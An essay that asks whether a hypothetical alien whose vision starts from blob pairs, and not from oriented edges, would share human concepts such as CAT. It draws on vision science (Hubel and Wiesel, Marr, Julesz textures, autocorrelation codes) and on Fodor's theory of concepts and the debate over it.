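# Comparing the concepts of minds with different perceptual primitives

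## The blob-pair alien and the four questions it raises

A perceptual primitive is a feature that a perceptual system detects first and builds its other representations from. Accounts of human vision usually treat the oriented edge as a primitive. An oriented edge is a change in brightness across a line at a particular place and angle, such as the vertical line where a dark door frame meets a pale wall. Other primitives are possible, and creatures that had them could learn to sort the same things we see. Whether these creatures would share our concepts is a question in the philosophy of mind, although much of the relevant evidence comes from vision science.

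In one thought experiment, a human and an alien look at the same cat, asleep on a stone step. The human's vision starts from oriented edges, such as the line of the cat's back against the stone or the two short slopes of an ear. The alien's eyes are about as sharp as ours, but its vision starts from pairs of blobs. A blob is a small patch summarised by its average brightness, with no direction. Each of the alien's early detectors handles two blobs some distance apart. It may compare them, fire only when both are present, or add to a running count of such pairs. No detector at this stage responds to a line or a slope as such. The alien's brain builds on the output of these detectors, and the alien can tell cats from foxes and cushions and remember the next day where it saw one. Does it have our concept of a cat? When it looks at the cat on the step, is it in the same state as we are?

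A concept is a mental representation that a creature uses to classify things and to think about them when they are absent. Someone with the concept CAT (capitals mark concepts) can identify the animal on the step as a cat and can also think about it later at work. The content of a mental state is what the state represents, as distinct from the physical state that represents it. When someone looks at the step, the content might be that a cat is lying there, while the physical state is a pattern of brain activity. The reference of a concept is whatever it picks out in the world, so CAT refers to all cats, including those nobody has met.

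### Why edges count as primitive in human vision

The physiological evidence came from cats. For *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetised animals while shining patterns of light on a screen in front of them. They tried to map each cell's receptive field, the region of the retina where light can change the cell's firing. Cells in the retina, and in the relay between eye and cortex, have round fields. Light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring suppresses it, or the reverse. A slit of light sweeping across such a field produces roughly the same response whatever its direction.

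Receptive fields in the cortex were different. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of the 303 cortical cells in the series as "simple", and in these the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side with straight boundaries between them. A field of that shape has a direction. For cells with a narrow central strip, turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. Diffuse light over the whole field had almost no effect.

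"Edge detector" is a loose name for these cells. Only 17 of the 233 had a field with just two regions, and the stationary stimulus they responded to best was a light area meeting a dark one exactly along the boundary. Another 78 had the narrow central strip and responded best to a slit, and 21 had a broad centre between two concentrated flanks. The experimenters studied the remaining 117 mainly with moving stimuli and did not categorise them. The recordings are better evidence that the cells are selective for orientation than that they are selective for edges in particular, so "oriented edge" is best read as a label for the whole family.

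Recordings of this kind show what makes a cell fire, but not what the firing is for. The vision scientist David Marr proposed that it serves the first task of vision, which is to construct a description of the image from which later stages can work out the surfaces and shapes in the scene. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, call the earliest version of this description the raw primal sketch. It consists of edge segments, bars, blobs and terminations, which are the places where a line stops. Grouping these elements into larger ones yields the full primal sketch. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, again lists blobs beside edge segments among the primitives. On this account, blobs are among the primitives of human vision too, which makes the alien less foreign than it first sounds. Marr's blobs differ from the alien's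 in having an orientation, a length and a width as well as a contrast.

The way in which Marr and Hildreth arrive at edges narrows the gap further. They first blur the image and then apply a filter that has no preferred direction. The two steps combine into one function of the distance *r* from the filter's middle:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here σ sets the scale of the blurring. The filter compares a round patch with the ring around it, much as retinal cells do. Its output passes from positive to negative across a sharp change of brightness, and a line of these zero-crossings marks the edge. Neurons could detect a zero-crossing if one unit fired when its patch was brighter than its surroundings, an adjacent unit fired when its patch was darker, and a third fired only when both did. On this model, a brain can detect an oriented edge by combining a column of these blob-like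 pairs, wired so that all must be active at once.

The human brain may not work this way. Egan, in her encyclopedia entry *Vision*, notes that later theorists have challenged the details of Marr's model. There are also doubts about whether early vision has a fixed set of spatial features at all. Marr and Hildreth themselves thought a simple cell was too unspecific to count as a feature detector, because a cell with a bar-shaped receptive field would fire more strongly for a bright edge than for a dim bar. A competing view held that early vision consists of channels, each tuned to one orientation and one fineness of light-dark alternation. In its extreme form, it held that the cortex analyses images into waves. Marr and Hildreth objected that the channels are too broadly tuned for this and the receptive fields too local.

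Other research gives different accounts of what vision starts with. *The dissociations of visual processing of "hole" and "no-hole" stimuli*, a brain-imaging study, builds on a theory in which the primitives are global and topological, so that vision begins by registering whether a figure has a hole in it. Siegel, in *Can Basic Perceptual Features Be Learned?*, argues that practice can make a perceiver newly sensitive to basic features. If so, a perceiver's primitives may change within one lifetime. Burnston and Cohen, in *Perception of Features and Perception of Objects*, reject the assumption that features must always come before objects. They argue from experiments that people sometimes represent an object, meaning only a bounded thing on a continuous path, without building it out of represented features, and that object perception sometimes shapes feature perception. If they are right,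 the human and the alien might both pick out the sleeping cat as one bounded thing through a process that depends little on edges or blob pairs.

Other research still favors edges. *Neural Substrates for Early Data Reduction in Fast Vision* (2024) uses the hypothesis that early vision compresses the scene into sketches made from edges and bars. *Saccadic trajectories deviate toward or away from optimally informative visual features* (2023) describes a model that selects the small patterns that transmit the most information within limits on bandwidth and storage. The model has no physiology built into it, but when researchers applied it to photographs of natural scenes, the patterns it selected closely resembled the bar- and edge-like receptive fields of the visual cortex. This is a problem for the alien example. If edges follow from efficiency alone, we would expect a creature that lived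 among the same objects under similar limits to have them too.

But neither the limits nor the purposes need be similar. Adelson and Bergen (1991) compare the simple measurements an observer could make of the light around it to a periodic table, and point out that a given organism will probably make only some of them. Marr thought it inconceivable that all seeing animals use the same representations. His example was the housefly, which steers by a few quantities, such as the angle and angular speed of a small patch against its background, and very probably has no representation of a surface. So blob-pair vision may be unlikely in a world like ours but still possible, which is all the thought experiment requires. The thought experiment would also work if the human primitives turned out to be holes rather than edges.

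### Carving at different levels

What counts as basic depends on the system. Marr illustrates this with numerals. The number sixty-four is 64 in decimal and 1000000 in binary. A reader can see immediately from the binary numeral that it is a power of two, but has to work this out from the decimal one. For one hundred, the decimal numeral is the one that makes it easy to see that the number is a power of ten. Each notation makes some information explicit and leaves other information in the background, where it may be hard to recover.

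Edges and blob pairs are related in a similar way. For the human, a pair of blobs is a composite, perhaps two small closed outlines made of edges, together with a comparison of what lies inside them. The alien would have to build an edge from a row of blob pairs lined up in one direction, each brighter on the same side. The two creatures carve the scene at different levels in the sense that each one's primitive is a composite for the other. "Primitive" therefore means basic for the stages that come after. *Application of the SP theory of intelligence* makes much the same point about perceptual features, which may work like atomic symbols for everything above them even though they are made from lower-level components.

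The choice of units affects what can be described briefly. The psychologist Fred Attneave drew a sleeping cat by marking the points where its contours change direction most sharply and joining them with straight lines. The result is plainly a cat, and it can be described with very few units if those units are edges. The alien would presumably need a great many blob pairs to describe the same drawing, though it might need very few to describe the mottling of a tabby's coat.

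The two descriptions may both be right. The philosopher J. L. Austin asked what the real shape of a cat could be, since cats move and have hair, and concluded that no procedure could settle it. Marr answered that there are procedures for describing a cat's shape to any desired precision. In his theory, a close-up of a cat gives descriptions at several scales, first the hairs, then the markings on the coat, then the parallel stripes that the markings form. A single blob at one scale is many elements at the scale below. Humans already describe one cat at several levels, and the alien differs in the level at which it starts.

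### Four questions in one

"Do they have the same concept?" contains at least four separate questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction.

The question may be about **reference**, that is, whether the alien's concept picks out the same animals as ours. We could test this by showing the alien kittens, lynxes and stuffed cats to see which ones it counts as cats. This assumes that there is a fact about which objects exist to be picked out. Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, denies this for natural scenes. He holds that discrete objects and the boundaries between them are matters of interpretation, relative to the observer's own language of representation. That may hold for clouds and undergrowth, but it seems less of a problem for cats, because a cat moves as a unit, separately from its surroundings.

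Two creatures could agree about which things are cats and still differ in **structure**. A creature's representational geometry is the pattern of distances between its internal states for a set of stimuli. A human's state for a tabby is probably closer to the state for a fox than to the state for a speckled cushion. In the alien, the cushion's state might be the closer one, with a narrow but reliable gap between it and the tabby's, so the alien would make no more mistakes than we do.

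A further question is how similar the two states are in **functional role**, which covers what causes a state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. If seeing a cat leads both creatures to expect purring and put the fish away, their states have much in common. They have less in common when described in more detail, because oriented edges help cause one state and blob pairs help cause the other.

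The last question is about **experience**, or what it is like for each of them to see the cat. Different primitives need not produce different experiences. On Marr's theory, people are aware of the primal sketch but unaware of the zero-crossings from which their brains construct it. He cites a portrait of Abraham Lincoln made up of coarse square blocks. The larger filters of the visual system carry an approximate likeness of the face the whole time, yet a viewer sees only blocks until she squints or defocuses the picture. If people can be unaware of so much early processing, the alien might also be unaware of its blob pairs, though the two experiences could still differ.

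### CAT and EDGE

The choice of concept matters as much as the choice of question. Besides looking a certain way, cats purr, scratch, leave hair on chairs and have kittens. A creature with the concept CAT can use any of these properties to correct its first visual impressions, so a difference in early vision may never affect the concept. This makes the alien more likely to share our concept of a cat, though it doesn't guarantee it.

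EDGE is harder, and the word has two meanings. The edge of the stone step is a physical boundary, and an alien that trips over it has good reason to form a concept of it. In early vision, an edge is a change of brightness in an image, which a shadow or a change of paint can produce as easily as the end of a surface. The difference in primitives matters for this second meaning, because human vision supplies such edges directly, while the alien's vision supplies only what is needed to construct them.

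Even so, an animal can detect edges without having the concept EDGE. Hubel and Wiesel's cats were under anaesthetic when their cells responded to edges, so presumably none of them was thinking about edges. Conversely, people are not aware of zero-crossings, but Marr and Hildreth had the concept and could teach it to others with some mathematics. An alien theorist could likewise define an oriented edge as a row of pairs that are all brighter on the same side, and this definition might pick out exactly the edges that we see. Even EDGE, then, could have the same reference for the alien as for us. It is more doubtful that the concept would have the same structure and role, because the alien would have reached by theory, and might seldom use, an idea that human vision relies on at every glance.

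## What edge codes and blob-pair codes keep and lose

How much the alien's vision differs from ours depends on what its detectors do with their two blobs. A detector that subtracts one blob's brightness from the other's is almost an edge detector. A detector that fires only when both blobs are present is less familiar, but it can still let the alien tell apart most of the same patterns. But if the brain only counts these pairs, some patterns that look different to us will look the same to the alien.

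### Difference pairs

The output of a difference pair is the amount by which one blob is brighter than the other. Consider a single line across an image, and let b(x) be the brightness at position x after blurring. Each value of b then describes one blob. For two blobs a distance h apart, with x midway between them, the output is

b(x + h/2) − b(x − h/2) = h·b′(x) + (h³/24)·b‴(x) + …

Expanding both terms on the left as Taylor series around x gives the right-hand side. The brightness at x and its curvature contribute equally to both terms, so they cancel. This leaves the slope b′ multiplied by h, plus corrections that begin with the third derivative b‴. Halving the distance between the blobs halves the slope term but cuts the first correction to an eighth, so when the blobs are much closer together than the width of the blur, the output is almost proportional to the slope. The slope is steep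 at an edge and zero across a uniform surface, so a detector that measures it is an edge detector.

Koenderink (2019), in *Vision, an Optical User Interface*, describes edge detectors as bilocal operators, meaning pairs of neighbouring points that pass on only the difference between their samples. Later stages receive a single number, with no sign that it came from two points. The pair also has a direction, along the line from one blob to the other, which a single blob lacks. Neither a single pair nor a single edge detector can establish the direction of an edge, since a weak edge straight across it and a strong edge at a slant may produce the same difference. In both cases, two measurements at right angles are enough to calculate the slope in every other direction.

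Oriented cells in real brains may work this way. *A Multi-Stage Model for Fundamental Functional Properties in Primary Visual Cortex* (Hesam Shariati and Freeman, 2012) models cells in the cat's cortex that each add the signals from two neighbouring inputs. Light excites one input and darkness excites the other, so adding them amounts to subtracting one blob from another. The blobs had a radius of 0.4 degrees of visual angle and lay 0.1 degrees apart, and the combined profile was indistinguishable from the derivative of a single blob. The model cells were less selective for orientation than real ones. Their response fell to half its maximum when a grating was about 50 degrees from the best orientation, whereas the response of most recorded simple cells halves within 30 degrees. Adding four more inputs lengthened the receptive field and brought the model closer to the recordings. So a single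 pair detects edges rather poorly, and several pairs side by side do better. Mouse recordings in *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex* are also consistent with subtraction, since the average receptive field of simple cells matches the difference between the average fields for light and for dark.

The differences in brightness between neighbouring blobs leave out one number, the overall level of brightness. Suppose a row of six blobs has the brightnesses 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. The differences are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, and the 6 marks the edge. The row 12, 12, 12, 18, 18, 18 has the same differences, so the differences alone do not determine the row. But anyone who knows that the first blob has a brightness of 2 can recover the others by addition. A code made of edge-detector outputs loses the same number. Koenderink notes a similar result for the filter that compares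 a patch with the ring around it. Its outputs at all scales add up to the original image, except for the average brightness.

An edge code loses much more if it keeps only the locations of the edges. A note of an edge between the third and fourth blobs would fit 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 equally well. In *Space Scale Localization, Blur, and Contour-Based Image Coding*, Elder and Zucker reconstructed images from their edges alone. The reconstructions had significant artifacts when they were based only on the brightness and contrast at each edge, but looked accurate once the blur of each edge was included. An alien that kept all its differences could therefore have more information about a scene than a human-like system that kept only a line drawing.

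The resemblance to edge detection weakens as the blobs move apart, because the corrections in the formula are no longer small. With pairs two places apart, the row above gives 0, 6, 6, 0, which spreads the edge over two outputs. Restoring the row from these outputs alone requires two known brightnesses, one at an odd place and one at an even place, because no pair compares an odd place with an even one.

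Wide pairs can still help with recognition. In *Receptive Field Structures for Recognition*, Balas and Sinha (2005) searched about 4.5 million detectors, each of which compared the average brightness of two rectangles. They used photographs of 21 people, reduced to 11 by 9 pixels, and scored how well each detector separated differences between two pictures of one person from differences between pictures of two people. The best detector scored about 0.71, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Pairs of widely separated regions were prominent among the top hundred when the sign of the output counted, but elongated edge and line detectors dominated when only its size counted. Balas and Sinha acknowledge that nobody had found cells with disconnected receptive fields in the human visual pathway. Their result makes the alien's detectors more plausible as tools for recognition,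 at least for faces in tidy photographs, but it is not evidence that humans have them.

*Dissociated Dipoles* presents a detector of this type in which the size of the regions and the distance between them can vary independently. Changing the distance moves the code gradually between edges and comparisons of whole regions, so there is no sharp line between an edge code and a code of difference pairs.

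### Conjunction pairs with their places

Here, 1 stands for a bright blob and 0 for its absence. A difference pair gives the same output for 11 and 00 because neither contains a difference. A conjunction pair fires for 11 but not for 10, 01 or 00. In both cases, other detectors are needed to distinguish the inputs that produce the same output.

In the pattern 1101, places 1, 2 and 4 are bright, so the detectors for the pairs 1-2, 1-4 and 2-4 fire. In 1011, the detectors for 1-3, 1-4 and 3-4 fire. The alien's brain can tell the two patterns apart as long as it keeps track of which detectors fired. If it has a detector for every pair of places, it can recover any pattern with at least two bright blobs, because a place is bright exactly when some firing pair includes it.

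A lone bright blob, however, makes no pair, so 1000, 0010 and 0000 all activate no detectors, and the alien would miss a single star in a black sky. It would miss more if its detectors covered only pairs a short distance apart. For example, if they covered only neighbouring pairs, 1011 and 0011 would both activate only the detector for places 3 and 4. An all-or-nothing detector also loses shades of grey, unless the brain has several detectors with different thresholds.

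Apart from such cases, an edge code and a code of conjunction pairs can identify the same patterns. They differ in what they make explicit, much as binary and decimal numerals do. For 1101, the differences between neighbours are 0, −1, +1, and the two non-zero values mark the sides of the gap. In the conjunction code, no detector responds to the gap, so the alien has to infer that the third place is dark from the fact that no pair including it responds. But if a cat's eyes shine in torchlight, a single conjunction pair can register two bright spots a certain distance apart. A brain that starts from edges has to find the outline of each eye and then calculate the distance.

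### Pooled pair counts

Now suppose that the alien's brain adds up its conjunction pairs by separation and discards their places. The two patterns then become indistinguishable:

| Code | 1101 | 1011 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between neighbours, left to right | 0, −1, +1 | −1, +1, 0 |
| Conjunction pairs with their places | 1–2, 2–4, 1–4 | 3–4, 1–3, 1–4 |
| Pooled pair counts at separations 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

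The second pattern is the first in reverse. Reversing a row moves the pairs but keeps the distance within each pair, so a pattern and its mirror image always have the same counts. In two dimensions, a separation has a direction as well as a length, so mirroring usually changes the counts. A half-turn preserves them, because the line between two points keeps its length and slant when rotated 180 degrees. A triangle of three blobs therefore has the same counts as its upside-down copy. Yellott (1993), in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*, gives the example of a field of upright letter As and a field of inverted ones at the same positions.

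These counts are a familiar quantity in mathematics. If f(x) is 1 at bright places and 0 elsewhere, the count at separation d is

C(d) = Σ f(x)·f(x + d)

where the sum runs over all places x. Each product is 1 only when both places are bright. C is the autocorrelation of the pattern, which measures how well the pattern matches a shifted copy of itself. One can also describe any image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. As Yellott explains, the autocorrelation fixes all the amplitudes and none of the phases. Shifting the whole pattern sideways changes only the phases, so an alien that relied on these counts could not tell from them where in its view the cat was.

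Chubb and Yellott (2000), in *Every discrete, finite image is uniquely determined by its dipole histogram*, proved that pooled counts determine an image if they cover every combination of brightnesses, including bright-dark and dark-bright pairs. Pooling alone therefore does not cause the loss. The proof gives a method of reconstruction, which works as follows for 1101. At separation 3 there is only one pair of places, and its left member is bright, so place 1 is bright. At separation 2 the left members are places 1 and 2, and both are counted as bright. At separation 1 the left members are places 1, 2 and 3, but only two of them are bright, so place 3 must be dark. The pattern contains three bright blobs, so place 4 is the third.

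At separation 2, 1011 has one pair with a bright left member and 1101 has two, so the counts distinguish them. This works only if the alien counts bright-dark pairs separately from dark-bright ones and the frame has a known size. Pairs that would extend past the frame aren't counted, which reintroduces information about place.

Chubb and Yellott doubt that human vision uses such a code. For all but the tiniest images, the full set of counts is much larger than the image, and their method needs separations of up to about half the image's width and height. They leave open whether a smaller set would be enough. Counting triples of bright blobs is another remedy, since Yellott had shown earlier that triple counts determine any finite black-and-white image except for its position. The alien that confuses 1101 with 1011 is thus a special case, because it counts only bright pairs and has no other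 record of where they were.

### Julesz's textures

Human vision may do something similar with textures. *Visual Textures, Machine Vision and Animal Camouflage* (Kiltie and Laine, 1992) explains that in vision science, a texture is any repetitive pattern of brightness, such as grass, sand or an animal's coat. The vision scientist Béla Julesz noticed that people can tell some textures apart at once, but others only by careful scrutiny. In the early 1970s, he and his colleagues proposed that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if both have the same proportion of black and the same pair statistics. Under this proposal, known as the Julesz conjecture, a person's first impression of a texture is in effect a set of pooled pair counts.

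For some years the evidence supported the conjecture, and some of the best came from inverted letters. Yellott reports that people usually fail to spontaneously tell a field of upright shapes from a field of inverted ones, though they can see that a single A is upside down when they attend to it. So the conjecture concerned one rapid kind of seeing, and even if it had been true, humans would have had other ways to recover what the counts left out.

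By 1981 the conjecture appeared to be false, and Julesz abandoned it. The best-known counterexample used two textures made of black and white squares. In each texture, coin tosses determine the colours of the first row and column, and a rule determines the rest. Every two-by-two block must contain an even number of black squares in the "even" texture and an odd number in the "odd" texture. People see the difference immediately, although the two procedures produce the same pair and triple statistics on average.

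Yellott objected to the words "on average" because a viewer sees two particular images. When he compared samples of the odd and even textures measuring 50 by 50 squares, their pair statistics were clearly different, so the textures did not refute the conjecture as he understood it. André Gagalowicz had already seen this problem and constructed textures that were easy to tell apart even though their pair statistics differed by only about 2 per cent, close enough to refute the conjecture for practical purposes.

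Yellott then found a simple way to make the match exact. In one version, suggested by Jonathan Victor, six letter Ts form a triangle, and the second pattern has six upside-down Ts at the same six places. A half-turn leaves the pair counts within each letter unchanged. The separations between any two letters also stay the same, with the roles of the two letters exchanged. But the triangle itself has not turned, so the second pattern is not just the first one upside down. Repeating each pattern at the same sites produces two textures with identical pair counts. People seem to tell these textures apart quite easily, but an alien with only pooled counts of bright pairs could not.

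Human texture vision must therefore use more than these counts. Julesz turned to local features that he called textons, which *Colour and Texture Descriptors for Visual Recognition* describes as elongated blobs with particular widths and orientations. This brought direction, which the alien's blobs lack, back into his theory. *Natural scene statistics relate to perceptual salience* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2013) describes human sensitivity to fourth-order correlations, which are relations among four points.

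Current models of human vision still include some pooling. The model in *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* multiplies the outputs of pairs of filters and averages the products over space. Such averages can account for the appearance of many textures. They discard position in a similar way to counts of blob pairs, though they differ from those counts because the filters are oriented. If the model is right, the vision of the alien with pooled counts most resembles our peripheral vision.

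### Recoding and losing information

A code assigns a state to each image. If different images always get different states, we can in principle recover each image from its state. A code that assigns two images the same state loses whatever distinguished them.

Later processing can compensate for an early code that rearranges information, but not for one that discards it. Let E be the alien's early code, and let g be all the processing that follows. If images A and B get the same early state, then E(A) = E(B), and so g(E(A)) = g(E(B)) for any g. A larger brain or years of training would change g, but the two results would still be equal. But if E can be undone, a suitable g can compute anything that human vision computes from the same image. The alien could even construct Marr's primal sketch directly from its own states, without first rebuilding the image.

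By this strict standard, even difference pairs lose information, because they omit the overall brightness. But edge detectors omit it too, so the two creatures don't differ in this respect. The relevant test for the comparison with humans is whether one code loses something that the other keeps. Conjunction pairs with their places pass this test except in special cases such as the lone star, while pooled counts of bright pairs fail it.

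A row that can be restored from its differences in principle may be hard to restore accurately in practice, because the differences must be added one after another and their errors accumulate. If each difference has an independent random error of typical size s, the error after n steps is about s√n, or ten times s after a hundred steps. A brain might also lack the neurons or the time to undo its early code. Two codes that permit the same discriminations may still differ in which images they place close together, which matters if sharing a concept requires a similar structure.

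A loss may be harmless. If 1011 never occurred in the alien's world, it wouldn't matter that the alien couldn't tell it from 1101. An alien with pooled counts could still tell cats from foxes, as long as their counts differed. It would confuse a cat's silhouette on a blank background with the same silhouette upside down. But if the stone step were also in view and only the cat turned over, the distances between cat and step would change, and the counts would generally change too.

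The alien could also tell the patterns apart by looking again with the left-hand end of each one covered. 1101 would become 101, with one pair at separation 2, and 1011 would become 011, with one pair at separation 1. The argument about later processing still holds, because the alien has obtained a new image instead of doing more with the old one. It would have to know which end it had covered, since covering the right-hand end reverses the result.

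## The view that concepts are shared when they refer to the same things

On the simplest view of concept sharing, an alien that can recognise cats already has our concept CAT, because its concept and ours both refer to cats. The blob pairs are only part of the mechanism that connects the alien's concept to the animals. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an electronic one both measure temperature, though one depends on the expansion of a liquid and the other on a change in electrical resistance.

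### The tie between CAT and cats

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1998) defends a theory of this kind in *Concepts*. He holds that a concept gets its content from a law connecting a property in the world to an event in the mind. DOG means dog because dogs cause thoughts containing DOG, or would if the thinker met any. Fodor says that the mind "resonates" to doghood, a term he borrows from the psychologist J. J. Gibson, and that how it does so makes no difference to the content.

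Helen Keller, the deaf-blind writer, could neither see nor hear dogs, yet Fodor counts her DOG as the same concept as his own. Dogs can also cause thoughts of dogs by less direct routes. A bell that rings when a dog shakes its head may make someone think of dogs, and so may tooth marks on bones from ancient Sumer. A thinker can also rely on an expert, whose thought of a dog then causes the thinker's own. These routes often involve other concepts and a good deal of inference, but in Fodor's view they only explain how the concept is connected to dogs, and are not part of what DOG means. He also holds that having one concept hardly ever requires having another. If so, the alien could have CAT without having EDGE.

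The alien's way of perceiving cats is closer to ours than Keller's was. The alien sees cats, with eyes about as sharp as ours, and the difference between edges and blob pairs is surely smaller than the difference between sight and touch. People regularly apply one concept through both sight and touch. A woman who sees a cat at dusk and later feels it in the dark uses the same concept both times. An opponent could object that she has a single concept connected to both senses, whereas the human and the alien have two concepts that may not match. But Keller and Fodor also had two concepts. Anyone who thinks that blob pairs make the alien's concept different needs to explain why touch did not make Keller's different.

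### Why similar concepts might not be enough

Fodor rejects the view that the alien's concept is merely similar to ours, because he thinks concepts must be public, meaning that different thinkers can have literally the same ones. Psychology relies on generalisations such as "thirsty people seek water". If everyone else's concept WATER differed from Fodor's, this generalisation would be true only of him. Similarly, "those who are afraid of cats avoid steps with cats on them" applies to both the human and the alien only if both can have thoughts about cats.

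Fodor also argues that similarity presupposes identity. Suppose two people agree that George Washington was the first American president and cut down a cherry tree, but only one of them thinks he had false teeth. We might call their concepts of Washington similar because they share most of their beliefs about him. Either they have the same belief about the cherry tree, in which case some contents are identical, or their beliefs about it are only similar, in which case we have explained similarity by appealing to more similarity.

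Lalumera (2005), in *Are Concepts Public?*, answers Fodor on behalf of two of his critics, Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz. Concepts can be similar because people recognise things using similar features, images or remembered percepts, none of which has to be a belief. This is a good reply for humans, but it helps less with the alien, which recognises things using different features, so the similarity would have to lie at some later stage. Lalumera also distinguishes three meanings of "public": the same reference and the same cognitive content (whatever distinguishes two concepts of one thing), the same reference with similar cognitive content, or the same reference alone. She thinks the last is enough for communication to begin, and that conversation then makes people's cognitive contents more alike. If so, the human and the alien could start talking about cats at once, even if they recognised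 them by different means.

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) give four reasons why similarity could not replace identity, then attack one proposal for measuring similarity. To apply their reasons to the alien, suppose that its closest concept to our CAT covers both cats and lynxes.

The most direct argument is from truth conditions. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is comatose. A theory that assigned "dead" a range of similar properties would therefore get the sentence's truth conditions wrong. Likewise, if a lynx is lying on the step, the human's thought that a cat is there is false, but the alien's corresponding thought is true. Requiring only rough truth doesn't solve the problem, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

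Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of the parts determine the meaning of the whole. Fodor and Lepore argue that it requires each part to keep the same meaning wherever it occurs. In their example, "cat" is similar in meaning to part of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence is similar to part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" is not similar to any part of the sentence about the explosion. The example shows that one expression can be similar to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being similar to the third. It is less clear that it shows what happens when one expression is part of another, since neither sentence contains the other. The alien is a better example of how a small difference in a part can become a large difference in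 the whole. Its CAT differs only a little from ours, as long as lynxes are rare. But when each concept is combined with WITH TUFTED EARS, ours picks out a few unusual pets while the alien's picks out mostly lynxes.

This also causes trouble for translation. A language has infinitely many sentences, so a translator needs a finite list of word pairs, such as "chat" and "cat", and rules for translating the sentences built from them. If the pairs match only roughly, the rules cannot guarantee that the sentences will match even roughly. For example, the alien might say something true that a dictionary translating its word as "cat" would turn into "Most cats with tufted ears live wild", which is false.

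The remaining argument concerns explanation by belief and desire. If someone wants something and believes that she will get it only by taking a certain action, then, other things being equal, she will try to take that action. Fodor and Lepore point out that this principle fails if the thing she wants and the thing her belief is about are merely similar. Someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in an imitation, however good. Similarly, if a human wants a cat and believes that she will find a lynx only by climbing a mountain, we cannot predict that she will climb it. We might make that prediction if we used the alien's concept to describe her desire.

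These arguments are convincing against a concept that covers the wrong animals. They are much weaker against Lalumera's middle option, which requires the same reference but only similarity in everything else. In a footnote, Fodor and Lepore assume that their opponents will keep the ordinary notion of two terms applying to the same things. The examples of the comatose Nixon and the tufted ears do not count against an opponent who uses that notion to require the same reference. The argument about belief and desire is harder to answer, because people can want a thing under one description and not under another. But this is also a problem for the view that reference is all that matters.

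### Cats or cat-like patterns

Two concepts can share a reference only if each has one. The alien's state occurs when the alien sees a cat, but it may also occur when the alien sees a fox in bad light. A theory of reference must explain why the state means *cat*, so that the fox counts as a mistake, rather than *cat or fox in bad light*, which would make the state correct both times. Fodor raised this disjunction problem in 1984 against causal theories of content, including those that identify a state's content with whatever causes the state in normal conditions.

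His answer was asymmetric dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, CAT means cat if there is a law that cats cause CAT, and if anything else that causes CAT does so only because cats do, but cats don't cause CAT because those other things do. Foxes cause the alien's state only when the alien mistakes them for cats, so they would stop causing it if cats stopped. But if better lighting stopped foxes from causing it, cats would still cause it. The dependence must also hold at each moment, not just in how the links arose. Otherwise, if a dog learned to salivate at a bell because the bell used to accompany food, its salivation would mean food.

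The blob pairs create a more serious difficulty. Suppose cats affect the alien only by producing a pattern, P, in its detectors, and P causes CAT. If P stopped causing CAT, cats would stop causing it too. But if all cats changed their appearance and no longer produced P, P would still cause CAT whenever something else produced P. The link from cats to CAT therefore depends on the link from P to CAT, and not the other way round, so by Fodor's test the alien's concept means P. By the same reasoning, a human's CAT would mean a pattern of edges. The two concepts would then refer to different things, and the view would imply that they are not shared, which is the opposite of what its supporters want.

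No real creature recognises cats by a single pattern, since cats look different from behind, and they also purr and have a smell. This rules out P as the content of CAT, because cats could still cause CAT by another route if P stopped doing so. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having several routes may leave no link on which all the others depend, and then the theory would assign CAT no content. A defender can point out that the cat is the one thing all these routes have in common, and that an alien with our concept would withdraw its judgement on finding that P came from a cushion. However, the defender cannot explain this by saying that the alien was trying to think about cats, because a causal theory is supposed to explain what makes a thought about cats.

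Critics make a similar complaint about the asymmetry. The alien's state is presumably some pattern of brain activity, which an electrode might produce even if cats could not. And the obvious explanation of why foxes cause CAT only because cats do is that the alien mistakes foxes for cats, which assumes that CAT already means cat. Fodor may have been claiming less than these objections suggest. Rey, in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, stresses that Fodor offered the condition only to settle which of several candidates a symbol means. If so, something else has to explain why the alien's state is about anything at all.

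Under Robert Rupert's "best test" theory (1999), a concept of a natural kind, meaning a category found in nature, refers to the kind whose members have caused the concept in the highest proportion of the thinker's actual encounters with them. If 95 of the 100 cats the alien has met caused CAT, but only 4 of 40 foxes did, CAT refers to cats. Blob patterns are presumably not a natural kind, so CAT cannot refer to them. The theory gives the right answer for both creatures, but it does so by limiting the candidates in advance. It also does not apply to a concept such as EDGE if edges in an image are not a natural kind either.

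These problems have no agreed solution. They are stronger objections to particular causal theories than to the idea that the human and the alien both refer to cats, because without a solution it would be just as unclear how two humans could both refer to cats.

### One reference, two concepts

The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that people can think of one thing in two ways without realising it. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, but people had to discover this. Someone who didn't know it could believe that the morning star was rising and deny that the evening star was. The two concepts have the same reference, so they must differ in some other way. Frege said they differ in their mode of presentation, which is how each concept presents its object.

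The alien could easily have two concepts of cats without knowing that they refer to the same animals. By day it recognises cats by the mottling of their coats, and at night by two bright spots a certain distance apart. If it has never connected the two, it might put out food for the daytime animal and run from the night-time one. To predict what the alien will do, we need to know which concept it is using, even though both refer to cats.

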